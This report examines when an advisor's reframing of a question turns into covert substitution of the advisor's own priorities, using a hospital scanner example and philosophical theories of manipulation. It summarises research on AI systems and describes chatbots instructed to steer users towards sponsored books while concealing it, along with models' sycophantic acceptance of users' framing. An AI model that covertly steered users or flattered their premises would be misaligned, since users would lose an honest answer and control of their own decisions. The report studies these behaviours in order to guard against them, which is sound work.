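# When an Advisor Changes the Question: Telling Legitimate Reframing from Covert Substitution of the Advisor's Priorities

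## What does it mean to reframe a question, and why is it sometimes the right thing to do?

To reframe a question is to reply to it in a way that changes it. A patient asks a pharmacist which antacid works fastest, and the pharmacist asks how long the pain has lasted. A couple ask a lawyer to tidy up a contract, and the lawyer tells them they do not need one. Professional advisors do this routinely, and it is a good part of what their clients pay for. But an advisor can also use reframing to steer a client. An advisor who would lose the argument on the client's question can often win it on a different one, and the client may never notice the switch. People now bring the same sort of question to AI systems, which raises the same concern about steering.

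In this report, the principal is the person or body that asks for advice and has to make the decision. The advisor is the human or AI system the principal consults. The question as asked includes any criteria the principal stated for a good answer, so "which machine is cheapest?" and "which machine is best?" are different questions even if the same machine is the answer to both. A reframing is a reply that changes the question, the options or the criteria the principal was going to use to decide. Covert substitution is a reframing that replaces the principal's priorities with the advisor's without the principal knowing.

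A reframing counts as covert substitution only if it meets both parts of that last definition. An advisor who argues openly for their own priorities is not being covert, and one who quietly improves a question by the principal's own standards has not substituted anything. The definition does not require bad intent, because the advisor may be acting on a sincere conviction rather than for a sales commission. In an AI system, the priorities can be a leaning that came from training or from the instructions of the company that deploys it.

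### A hospital buys a scanner

In this invented example, a hospital manager has to choose between two scanners and asks an advisor which gives more scans per euro over five years. Scanner A costs €1.2 million and does 60,000 scans in that time, or 50 for every €1,000. Scanner B costs €0.9 million and does 40,500, or 45 for every €1,000. The answer to the question as asked is A, which gives about 11 percent more scans per euro.

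One advisor answers "scanner A" and separately mentions that scanner B uses less electricity, if that matters to the person asking. Another replies that "the real question is which scanner is sustainable" and recommends B.

Both advisors care about energy use, and both have told the manager about it. The first also answered the manager's question. The second recommended B, which loses on the manager's stated criterion, and a busy manager might well come away believing that B had won on it. The words "the real question" make that mistake more likely because they present the switch as a discovery about what the manager wanted all along.

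If the hospital's board has promised to cut its energy use and the manager has forgotten, the second advisor has raised something the manager badly needs to hear. We can't tell from the wording of the reply whether it is good advice or covert substitution.

### Four ways to change a question

The least controversial kind of reframing corrects a false presupposition. The manager assumes that the hospital will use every scan a machine can do. If it will have only 40,000 patients to scan over the five years, A delivers 33 scans per €1,000 and B delivers 44, so B becomes the better choice by the manager's own criterion. An advisor who knew the patient numbers and still answered "A" would have done the division correctly but led the hospital to a bad purchase. The manager can also check the correction, since it depends on patient numbers, not on anyone's values.

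An advisor can also widen the options. The hospital could lease a scanner, buy a refurbished one, or pay for evening shifts on the one it already has. The advisor could still skew the decision somewhat by choosing which options to suggest, but the manager can compare them all on the original measure, scans per euro.

Adding a criterion is more delicate, as with the electricity remark. If the two prices leave out the power bill, an advisor who mentions electricity is only correcting the sum, because the manager's criterion already covers it. If the prices include the power bill, electricity can matter only if the manager cares about it for its own sake, and the advisor can't learn that from a spreadsheet. The advisor has to leave that judgment to the manager or make it on the manager's behalf.

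Finally, an advisor can replace the question outright, as the second advisor did by substituting sustainability for scans per euro. Replacement is sometimes plainly right. If someone asks which antacid is best for a crushing pain that runs down the left arm, the advisor should tell them to call an ambulance, and comparing antacids first would do harm. But replacement depends most on the advisor's view of what the principal ought to care about, so it leaves the most room for covert substitution.

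The kind of reframing therefore says something about the risk, without settling whether a particular reply is legitimate. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, but their work on manipulation and autonomy suggests four tests to put to any reframing:

- The explicitness test: does the advisor say that it is changing the question, and why?
- The answer test: does the principal still get an answer to the question as asked?
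- The decline test: can the principal set the reframing aside at little cost, and will the advisor respect that?
- The endorsement test: would the principal, informed and reflecting, approve of the advisor having reframed the question?

### What goes wrong when an advisor never reframes

An advisor who answered only the question the principal asked could never commit covert substitution, but would also help the hospital buy a scanner it doesn't have the patients for.

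Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already lean towards that rule. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user. It uses the term "framing sycophancy" for replies that adopt the user's premises without probing or challenging them. Cheng and colleagues put 3,027 open-ended advice questions to 11 models and compared the replies with answers that people had written. GPT-4o judged whether each answer accepted the question's framing. The models' answers did so in 88 percent of cases, and the people's in 60 percent. The study also tested the models on 3,777 statements from a Reddit advice forum that rest on a shaky assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models left 86 percent of those assumptions unchallenged.

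Accepting the framing 88 percent of the time does not mean that the models gave bad advice that often. Plenty of questions have little wrong with them, which is presumably why people also accept the framing more often than not. The human answers only record what a crowd did, and Cheng and colleagues say that ideal behaviour remains an open question.

Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues is harder to explain away. They took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. In every case, the readers had sided with the person posting. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side, then gave both versions to the models separately. On average, the models accepted the framing of both versions in 76 percent of pairs. A person who heard both accounts of a quarrel would want to question at least one of them.

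Telling a model to push back more does not fix this. Cheng and colleagues instructed models to be less accepting "when it is appropriate to do so", and the models tended to apply the instruction to everything or to nothing. GPT-4o's acceptance rate on the ordinary advice questions fell almost to zero, 58 percentage points below the human rate. A principal would probably not put up for long with an advisor who disputes the premises of nearly every question. The models need judgement about which questions to reframe, and an instruction to reframe more or less often does not supply it.

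Later work suggests that the acceptance rate depends on factors the principal has no reason to know about. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, reran part of the benchmark on newer models, using 1,000 posts whose writers Reddit readers had judged to be at fault. ChatGPT accepted the poster's framing about 30 percentage points more often in the consumer chat window than through the API, the programming interface that researchers usually test. Gemini accepted it slightly less often in the chat window, and DeepSeek showed no significant difference. Klem and Peters also sent every post to the chat windows three times. All three replies were rated the same on framing in only 73.5 percent of cases, so whether a person's framing is challenged can change from one try to the next even if the story stays the same.

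There is little evidence that models learn to accept a user's framing because people prefer advisors who do. Developers train models partly on pairs of replies in which one is marked as preferred. Cheng and colleagues examined such data and found that the preferred replies were more validating and less direct, but no more accepting of the user's framing. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three small open models through each stage of training. The models' combined scores on the ELEPHANT tests of sycophancy were between 41 and 53 percent after initial training on raw text, and between 74 and 84 percent after training on worked examples of questions and answers. The preference stage that followed moved the scores by four points at most. The combined score mixes framing with other kinds of sycophancy, so this evidence is indirect, but it fits the idea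 that models pick up the habit of accepting a question's framing while they are learning to answer questions. If so, the habit is little evidence of what principals would want on reflection.

Reframing still carries risks, but an advisor's silence about the framing can also harm the principal, and that risk grows with the stakes. This is why Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) would have AI advisors question the framing of consequential decisions.

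### Reframing in practice

AI systems sometimes reframe. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed conversations with Claude, the family of models made by their employer, Anthropic. From a week's sample in February 2025, they kept the 308,210 conversations that called for some subjective judgement and had a Claude model classify how the assistant responded to the values the user expressed. It classed 6.6 percent as reframing, defined as "acknowledging core concerns while redirecting toward alternative perspectives". About a third of the conversations had no user values to respond to, and among the rest, the share was about one in ten. Of all the conversations, 5.4 percent were classed as outright resistance and 42.7 percent as some degree of support.

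Reframing was disproportionately common in conversations about mental health and relationships. A user might talk about self-improvement or physical attractiveness, and Claude would answer in terms of emotional validation. A kind friend might do the same, but Claude may also be replacing the user's values with its own in conversations where the user is least inclined to argue. The classification can't distinguish between the two because it records only what happened to the user's values, not whether the user got an answer, noticed the change or was glad of it. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its summary of the study, where it says the data do not show whether Claude's repeating a user's values back to them is apt or "pure sycophancy". It is mildly reassuring that Claude stated its values more explicitly when it resisted or reframed than when it went along.

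How much reframing a principal gets also depends on the model and the language. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, a follow-up from July 2026, found that pushing back on false assumptions was among the distinctive behaviours of Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.6 was more likely to stay within the scope of the request. Claude challenged assumptions more in English and Russian and affirmed people's ideas more in Hindi and Arabic. These differences are small compared with the variation between conversations, but the study controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so differences in what people asked for are unlikely to explain them.

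Even a very light reframing can do a lot of good. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as a set of assertions with the same content. These ranged from the bare claim through "I believe that" to "I am convinced that", which gave 440 prompts in all. Three models answered the prompts, and two models graded the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, and replies were more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded.

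Dubois and colleagues tried turning the assertions back into questions before the model answered. In one version, the model itself restated the user's claim as a question, in quotation marks, and then answered it. In the other, a separate model rewrote the claim and passed only the question to the answering model. Both versions reduced sycophancy more than an instruction to reply "without being sycophantic" did, and the separate rewriter worked best. The prompts were synthetic, each exchange lasted a single turn, and the median score was low to begin with, at 1. Still, the gain came from reopening something the user had treated as settled, a change that most people would hardly call a reframing.

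The version that worked best had a separate model rewrite the claim beforehand, but nothing in that setup requires showing the user the new question. When the model instead restates the claim in its reply, the user can see the change and object. Dubois and colleagues warn that automated reframing "could alter user intent in subtle ways", particularly in medical and mental health advice.

That warning matters for any AI built to do what its principal intends. Such a system usually also talks with the principal while they work out what they intend, so it can shape the intention it then carries out. For example, it could lead a hospital manager to want the sustainable scanner, and still be following the manager's instructions when it orders B.

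## What makes an influence on someone's thinking manipulative?

Whether an advisor has manipulated someone depends on how the advisor changed their mind. Good advice often changes people's minds, so a hospital manager's new preference for scanner B is no evidence against the advisor who recommended it. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives the person reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. Most people use the word "manipulation" as a criticism.

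That description covers too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that someone who wears a smart suit to a job interview hopes to impress by something other than argument, yet it would be odd to call that manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes an influence manipulative. None is generally accepted, but each identifies something that can go wrong when an advisor changes the question.

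### Hiding, tricking and pressing

People who discover they were manipulated often complain that they didn't see it happening. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) builds on this complaint, defining manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. By this definition, a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level to get people to eat more of it is influencing them covertly, because they can see the salad but probably don't realize why it is there.

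Guilt trips are harder to explain as hidden influence. *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* discusses Barnhill's example of a father who thinks his daughter Janice should save her money instead of going to Brazil, so he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She cancels the trip, even though she may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one, because a person who knows about an influence can adjust for it. But Janice can adjust for her father's tactics and still feel guilty. And some open pressure was never meant to be hidden, such as a teenager's nagging for a phone.

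Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead treats manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray by moving their beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. A belief should be true, a desire should fit what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and an emotion should suit the situation. This explains why a guilt trip is manipulative and a deserved telling-off isn't. In Barnhill's example, Janice has embezzled money and her father spends the weekend telling her to give it back. He makes her feel just as guilty, but this time she has something to feel guilty about.

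On Noggle's account, people can also manipulate others while saying only true things. Ideally, we attend to what is true and relevant to our decision, so someone can lead us astray by dwelling on what matters less or leaving out what matters more. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried about layoffs at work, and Jack brings them up so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. The layoffs matter a lot to Jill, but they have nothing to do with the holidays. Jack has increased their salience, which is how strongly a consideration holds someone's attention, regardless of its actual weight.

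An influencer can also slip in an assumption. Barnhill borrows an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin, in which Americans rename their War Department the "Department of Defense". Defence presupposes a threat, so people who adopt the new name also accept that someone is threatening the country, perhaps without considering whether that is true. Similarly, "The real question is which scanner is sustainable" presupposes that the manager's own question wasn't the real one.

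Nagging is a problem for the trickery account because it involves no trick. The parent who finally buys the phone knows what the teenager wants, and the teenager has told no lies. Noggle's more recent theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats giving in to pressure as a mistake too, because the parent acts against their own better judgement. Some parents do, but others may have sensibly decided that buying the phone is worth it to end the nagging.

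Nagging looks more like pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been possible but awkward, so the doctor's influence falls between persuasion and coercion. But defining manipulation as pressure leaves out Iago, who wrecks Othello's marriage with hints and misleading evidence, without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation. We could define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but that wouldn't explain why the two belong together.

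### Reasons, and whether the influencer cares about them

One suggestion is that manipulation interferes with a person's ability to respond to reasons. Jason Hanna describes manipulation, or at least some types of it, as the intentional use of nonrational means that make a person's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally gets in the way of someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Moti Gorin calls manipulation a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

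*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a case that shows the appeal of this approach. Ms Jackson is ninety, very ill, and adamant that she wants a treatment for one of her lesser ailments. Her doctor thinks the treatment would be wasted on her and should go to a younger or healthier patient, but he doesn't want to tell her so. Instead of saying that 90 percent of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10 percent do not. She decides it is too risky and goes home believing she made the decision herself. Everything he told her about the risk was true, yet this is a clear case of covert substitution, because he replaced her priorities with his own solely by choosing which number to give her.

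But a manipulator can also use good reasons. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk thinks she has manipulated them, though it is hard to say what she interfered with, since they responded well to real reasons. It is also unclear which reasons count, because an advisor who talks a client out of a foolish plan makes the client worse at pursuing the plan but better at pursuing their own good.

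Klenk's solution is to look at how the influencer chose the method. Someone trying to persuade you wants you to see the reasons, and would try something else if the method didn't show you any. A manipulator uses whatever works. Sometimes good arguments work best, as they did for the politician, but she would have dropped them if a catchy song had won more votes. Klenk doesn't require persuaders to be kind, so a marketer who puts up a poster listing a new medicine's actual benefits need not care about anyone who walks past it. He used to call the manipulator's lack of concern for showing reasons "carelessness". He now prefers "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the old word made people think of laziness, when many manipulators are careful schemers.

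This account explains nagging, guilt trips and the cafeteria with a single idea, but it is broad. A job applicant who chose a smart suit because it works would seem to count as a manipulator. Klenk accepts some results of this kind. He thinks lovers and the parents of young children often manipulate without doing anything wrong. But then we can't conclude that an influence is objectionable just because it is manipulative.

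This many counterexamples may mean that no definition will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation has many typical features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and ulterior motives, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient on its own. Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book develops a similar view. He thinks that when we call an influence manipulation, we are comparing it to operating a machine, and that the comparison fits better when more of the typical features are present. Barnhill has her own definition but admits that this view is tempting, and jokes that she will fall back on it when someone brings her seventeen counterexamples.

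A concept can be useful without precise boundaries. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, adapt a comparison with mountains, which geologists study without knowing exactly how small a mountain can be. The drawback, they point out, is that if no single feature is common to all cases of manipulation, no single moral objection applies to all of them.

### Was the advisor manipulating the hospital manager?

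The advisor recommended scanner B as the sustainable choice, though scanner A does better on the manager's own measure. The accounts differ on whether that reply was manipulative, and most of them can't settle the question without more information.

On the hidden-influence account, whether the advisor's influence is manipulative depends largely on who has the figures. A manager with both prices and both scan counts can find out in a minute that B loses, so the influence is easy to discover and probably isn't manipulation. If only the advisor has the figures, the manager can't easily discover how changing the question affected the result.

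On the trickery account, whether an advisor is manipulative depends on what the advisor believes. An advisor who knows that electricity is a minor matter for this hospital, and plays it up anyway, is doing what Jack did to Jill. So is one who hopes the manager will think that B won on cost. Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own ideals, much as we call someone a liar for saying what they themselves believe to be false. So an advisor who sincerely thinks that every hospital should put energy first, and who isn't trying to create a false impression, is not manipulating anyone, however wrong they are about the hospital.

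Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, imagines a man called Egon who is convinced that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they best serve his interests. Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions, but on Werner's reading of Noggle, his sincerity means he never manipulates anybody. Few advisors are like Egon, but plenty sincerely believe that everyone should share their cause. The sincere energy enthusiast may not be a manipulator, but the reply can still be covert substitution, which doesn't require bad intent.

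According to the pressure account, the advisor did nothing wrong, because the manager can ignore a single sentence without losing anything. The advisor would have done wrong on this account by adding that no responsible hospital would buy scanner A, because the manager would have to risk looking irresponsible to get the scanner they asked about.

If manipulation is a failure to track reasons, whether the advisor manipulated the manager depends on whether the hospital has a reason to save energy. If the board has promised to cut energy use, the advisor has pointed the manager towards a reason that applies. Even then, a manager who buys B believing that it gives more scans per euro may have bought the right scanner for the wrong reason. On Renzo's version, this was manipulation if the advisor intended it.

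For Klenk, it matters why the advisor said "the real question". The advisor may have thought it the clearest way to raise a neglected point, or may have noticed that clients stop arguing when they hear it. On Cohen's view, the reply falls somewhere in the middle because the advisor isn't open about the switch but doesn't exert pressure. If the advisor earned a commission on scanner B, the reply would be much closer to the clear cases of manipulation.

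### How the accounts support the tests

An advisor can avoid the charge of hidden influence by being open about the influence, which is what the explicitness test checks. Susser and colleagues think that once someone knows about an influence, they can take it into account when they decide. An advisor who says "I'm going to answer a different question, because I think you should care about energy" lets the manager do that.

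The pressure account supports the decline test. The problem with the doctor in the 1986 example is that saying no has become awkward. An advisor who makes it easy to say no, and doesn't sulk afterwards, has removed the pressure.

The view of manipulation as trickery and the view of it as a failure to track reasons both support the answer test. Noggle counts the deliberate omission of relevant information as manipulation, and the most relevant information here is that A does better than B on the measure the manager chose. An honest answer to the question as asked includes that fact. The manager can then give energy whatever weight they think it deserves, without any false belief about what they would give up by choosing B.

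The endorsement test comes mainly from theories of autonomy, which focus on whether a person would stand behind how they reached a decision. Klenk's account doesn't support any of the tests so directly, because two advisors can write the same reply with different motives. He suggests identifying the motive by working out whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if that one had revealed no reasons. This is hard to do with a human advisor, who gives each client one reply and might not remember why.

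### If some frame is unavoidable, can choosing one be manipulative?

A frame is a way of presenting a choice that makes some of its features more prominent, and every presentation of a choice has one. Ms Jackson's doctor had to give the risk as a survival rate or a death rate, and even if he had given both, he would have had to say one first. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, argue that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level and might as well choose the salad. They conclude that choosing a frame deliberately can't be manipulative.

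The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway carriage so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this. Similarly, advisors can't avoid influencing people by accident, but that doesn't permit them to do it on purpose.

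The story refutes the argument that choosing a frame is always innocent, but it doesn't show that choosing one deliberately is always wrong. Jones is guilty partly because he wanted to make his rival late. A passenger who deliberately leans away to spare someone with a broken arm is also choosing whom to bump. A doctor may choose to give the survival rate because patients tend to misunderstand the mortality rate. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it exploits a weakness in how people decide, but not if it tries to correct that weakness. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

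The argument that framing is unavoidable does little to excuse an advisor who replaces the question. The advisor had to name one scanner first and choose some wording for the result. But they didn't have to leave the result out, and the advisor who answered "scanner A" included it.

### Can a new frame show someone a real reason?

The case against framing rests largely on experiments in which people change their minds when only the wording changes. In the best known, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72 percent chose the certain programme. A second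 group read the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22 percent chose the certain programme when told that 400 people would die under it.

Saving 200 out of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die, so it is hard to see how both groups could be choosing well. Tversky and Kahneman treated the reversal as a failure of rational choice. The same reversal could happen with the scanners. Scanner A does 11 percent more scans per euro than B, which is the same as B doing 10 percent fewer than A. A manager whose choice depends on which figure they hear is making a mistake that an advisor could exploit.

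The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, however, argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that a person can rationally value the same thing differently under different frames, even while knowing that it is the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail for Troy. Agamemnon can see the act as murdering his daughter or as obeying the goddess who demands it, and he knows that these are the same act. But each description brings out a real reason for or against it, and someone who could see it in only one way would understand it less well.

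Many philosophers and economists would resist that conclusion, because a person whose preferences depend on the description can seem to have no settled view of what to do. But an advisor doesn't need to go as far as Bermúdez. If the manager hasn't thought about energy, calling the choice a question of sustainability adds a consideration, and nobody has to think it irrational to change one's mind after learning something new.

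A useful check is whether the principal could say what the new frame had shown them. A manager who moves to B after hearing about sustainability can point to the electricity. Ms Jackson couldn't point to anything, because a 10 percent death rate and a 90 percent survival rate give the same information. But the check doesn't show how much weight the manager should give the electricity, and a real reason can still crowd out more important ones, as Jill's layoffs did. The check also doesn't cover every good use of a frame. Gorin mentions a doctor who uses a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the decision supported by the patient's own considered judgement. The wording reveals no new reason but helps the patient act on reasons they already have, and Gorin still counts its use as manipulation.

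### Judging an influence without settling the definition

The depressed patient's doctor may be manipulating the patient and still be doing the right thing. We don't have to decide whether to call it manipulation before discussing whether he should have told the patient what he was doing. Barnhill later came to a similar view. She argued in 2022 that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the specific feature of an influence that led someone to call it manipulation, and then asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes this practical attitude from the stronger view, held by Ackerman and Cohen, that no definition is possible.

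The four tests follow the practical approach. Someone who thinks manipulation is hidden influence and someone who thinks it is pressure can agree on the answers to all four and still disagree about whether to call the influence manipulative. They may also disagree about how much each answer matters, since an advisor who openly changes the question but applies heavy pressure will look far worse to the person who defines manipulation as pressure.

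## Is it enough that the advisor says it is changing the question?

An advisor can usually pass the explicitness test by saying in a sentence or two that it is changing the question, and why. How much the principal learns depends on what those sentences contain. Experiments with sponsored recommendations also suggest that many people who receive a disclosure follow the advice anyway.

### What there is to disclose

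An advisor can disclose that the question has changed, the reason for changing it, and whose interest the change serves. The advisor who told the hospital manager that "the real question is which scanner is sustainable" did none of these clearly. To disclose the change, the advisor has to mention both questions:

> "You asked which scanner gives more scans per euro. I'm going to answer a different question, about which scanner uses less electricity. The answer is B."

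The manager now knows that the advisor hasn't compared the scanners on cost, and can ask again. But they don't know why the advisor would rather talk about electricity. A fuller reply adds the reason:

> "I'm doing this because your board promised last year to cut the hospital's energy use, and I think that should affect what you buy."

This gives the manager a claim to check. They might look up the promise and find that it covers only heating. If the advisor's reason is instead that hospitals ought to do more about climate change, there is nothing to look up, but the manager can still disagree with it. The last thing to add is whose interest the change serves:

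> "You should also know that the manufacturer of B pays me a commission."

An advisor without a commission might say, "This is a cause I care about, and I bring it up with every client." An AI advisor might have to say that the company deploying it told it to favour efficient equipment.

Suppose the advisor earns the commission, announces the change of question, and gives the board's promise as the reason, but doesn't mention the commission. Everything the manager has heard is true, and the reason may be good. But the manager thinks the advisor raised energy for the hospital's sake. If the advisor actually raised it for the commission, this is still covert substitution. So the "why" in the explicitness test has to include the advisor's interest as well as the argument for the new question.

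Some philosophers think hidden motives make an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Radim Belohrad's view that manipulators always present intentions that differ from their real ones. Open tactics such as nagging are a problem for this definition too, but they don't weaken the case for asking advisors to disclose their interests. As the encyclopedia points out, exaggerating the merits of one option probably works best on someone who thinks they are getting objective advice.

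Commissions are easy to disclose because the advisor knows about them. A sincere energy enthusiast may not think there is anything to disclose, since they believe they are giving good advice. An AI system may have a leaning from its training that it can't report accurately.

An advisor can also disclose its interest without disclosing that it changed the question. The manager would learn from a "Sponsored" label next to scanner B that someone had paid to promote it, but not that the recommendation was not based on scans per euro. Most evidence about disclosure by AI advisors concerns such labels.

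### Could the advisor defend the influence in public?

A related test is what would happen if the influence became public. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that principles of justice should be public, so that people can know the principles they live under and still accept them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein borrowed the idea in *Nudge* (2008) for their publicity principle, which forbids a government to adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens. They think the principle counts against subliminal messages even in a good cause.

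A government can satisfy this principle without disclosing anything, as long as it could defend the policy if asked. Under a stricter version, the influence must still work on people who know about it. In a 2005 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Alan Strudler suggests that an influence is manipulative if it succeeds "only because the person is unaware" of how it works.

The scanner advisor could comfortably tell a conference that hospitals should think about energy, but would be less comfortable admitting, "I call it the real question because clients stop arguing when I do." Admitting this to the manager would also stop the phrase from having that effect, so calling it "the real question" fails both versions of the test.

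But the two versions don't always give the same result. The philosopher Luc Bovens thought that defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing, "typically work best in the dark". He also suggested that students who learn that their school cafeteria has rearranged the food to improve their diet may eat less of the healthy food. Yet the cafeteria manager could defend the arrangement to any parent. Nagging, by contrast, works well in the open, but few people would defend it as a way to treat a friend.

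An influence can therefore survive disclosure without being legitimate. It may survive because it gives people a good reason, or because they can't resist it even when they know about it. We can't tell which from the experiment alone if it finds that the influence still works.

When an advisor is talking to one person, telling that person something is better than asking whether it could be said in public. The publicity test is more useful for the hidden instructions a company gives its AI advisor. The company can ask whether it would be willing to publish them, and if an instruction is to conceal something from the user, the company should be suspicious of its own answer.

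### Defaults still work on people who know about them

In 2011, a House of Lords report on behaviour change said that governments should judge a nudge partly by how covert it is. The report preferred direct disclosure on ethical grounds but settled for nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because fuller disclosure might make them less effective. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested whether disclosure would make nudges less effective.

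In one experiment, Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that records which medical treatments a person wants if they become too ill to say. The form came with default answers already ticked, which favoured prolonging life for half the participants and comfort for the other half. Some participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form and the rest only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

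Among people who didn't know about the defaults, 46.9 percent chose comfort over a given treatment when comfort was the default, and 30.2 percent did when prolonging life was the default. The gap, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes, was about 17 percentage points. Among people who knew beforehand, it was about 10 points. When Loewenstein and colleagues told the first group about the defaults and let them choose again on a blank form, the gap was still 11 points.

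So the warning may have weakened the default's effect without removing it. The warning was fairly thorough, since it told participants that other people had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to treat the ticked answers as a recommendation. The gap on the second form is odder, because nothing on that form pushed people either way. Loewenstein and colleagues aren't sure what caused it, but suggest that the original default may have led people to think about the choice in ways that favored it. If so, a later disclosure wouldn't undo that thinking. The same could happen to a manager who has spent ten minutes thinking about sustainability before learning of the commission.

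The default had no detectable effect on the general question of whether to prioritise comfort or a longer life. More than three quarters of every group chose comfort, whichever option was the default. People who already know what they want may need less protection from an advisor than people who are still deciding.

In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment on donations to climate protection. A default raised the amount people gave, and telling them about its likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly reduce the effect.

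Both results are good news for a government that wants to use defaults honestly, since it can tell people about them and lose little of their effect. They are less encouraging for anyone who hopes, as Susser and colleagues do, that knowing about an influence lets a person adjust for it. Some participants may have adjusted and others may have seen no need to, but on average the default still influenced their choices.

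### Sponsored books and five chatbots

A default is a mild influence and involves no argument. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied disclosure when an AI advisor is actively trying to persuade. They ran two preregistered experiments, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. In these experiments, 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read ebooks each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495.

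The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored", so sponsored books should have been no better suited to the reader than the others. Someone choosing without outside influence would pick one about 20 percent of the time. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2, depending on the participant.

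In one chat group, the sponsored book came first, with its normal description. In another, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored book and never to reveal that it was doing so. A third group got the same persuasion, but these people were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and they saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. For the last group, the researchers told the model to persuade people subtly enough that they wouldn't notice.

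| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Kept the book before and after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1%, then 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3%, then 27.0% |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6%, then 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.8%, then 33.8% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2%, then 33.0% |

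Persuasion made a large difference, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded. The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They may still help somewhat, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The comparison is also less secure than one within a single experiment, because Salvi and colleagues recruited the groups in separate experiments a few weeks apart. But even a fall of 15 points would have left the labelled group choosing sponsored books about twice as often as the search group, so the labels clearly didn't remove the effect of persuasion.

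The hidden persuasion group is a fairer comparison because it was part of the same experiment as the labelled group. Sponsored books did 14.8 points better with labels than with hidden persuasion. Models that had to avoid suspicion held back, writing an average of only 29 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, compared with 64 more when sponsored books were labelled. An advisor who admits to promoting something and then pushes hard can therefore have more influence than one who hides it. But people found hidden persuasion much harder to spot, so they had less chance to object.

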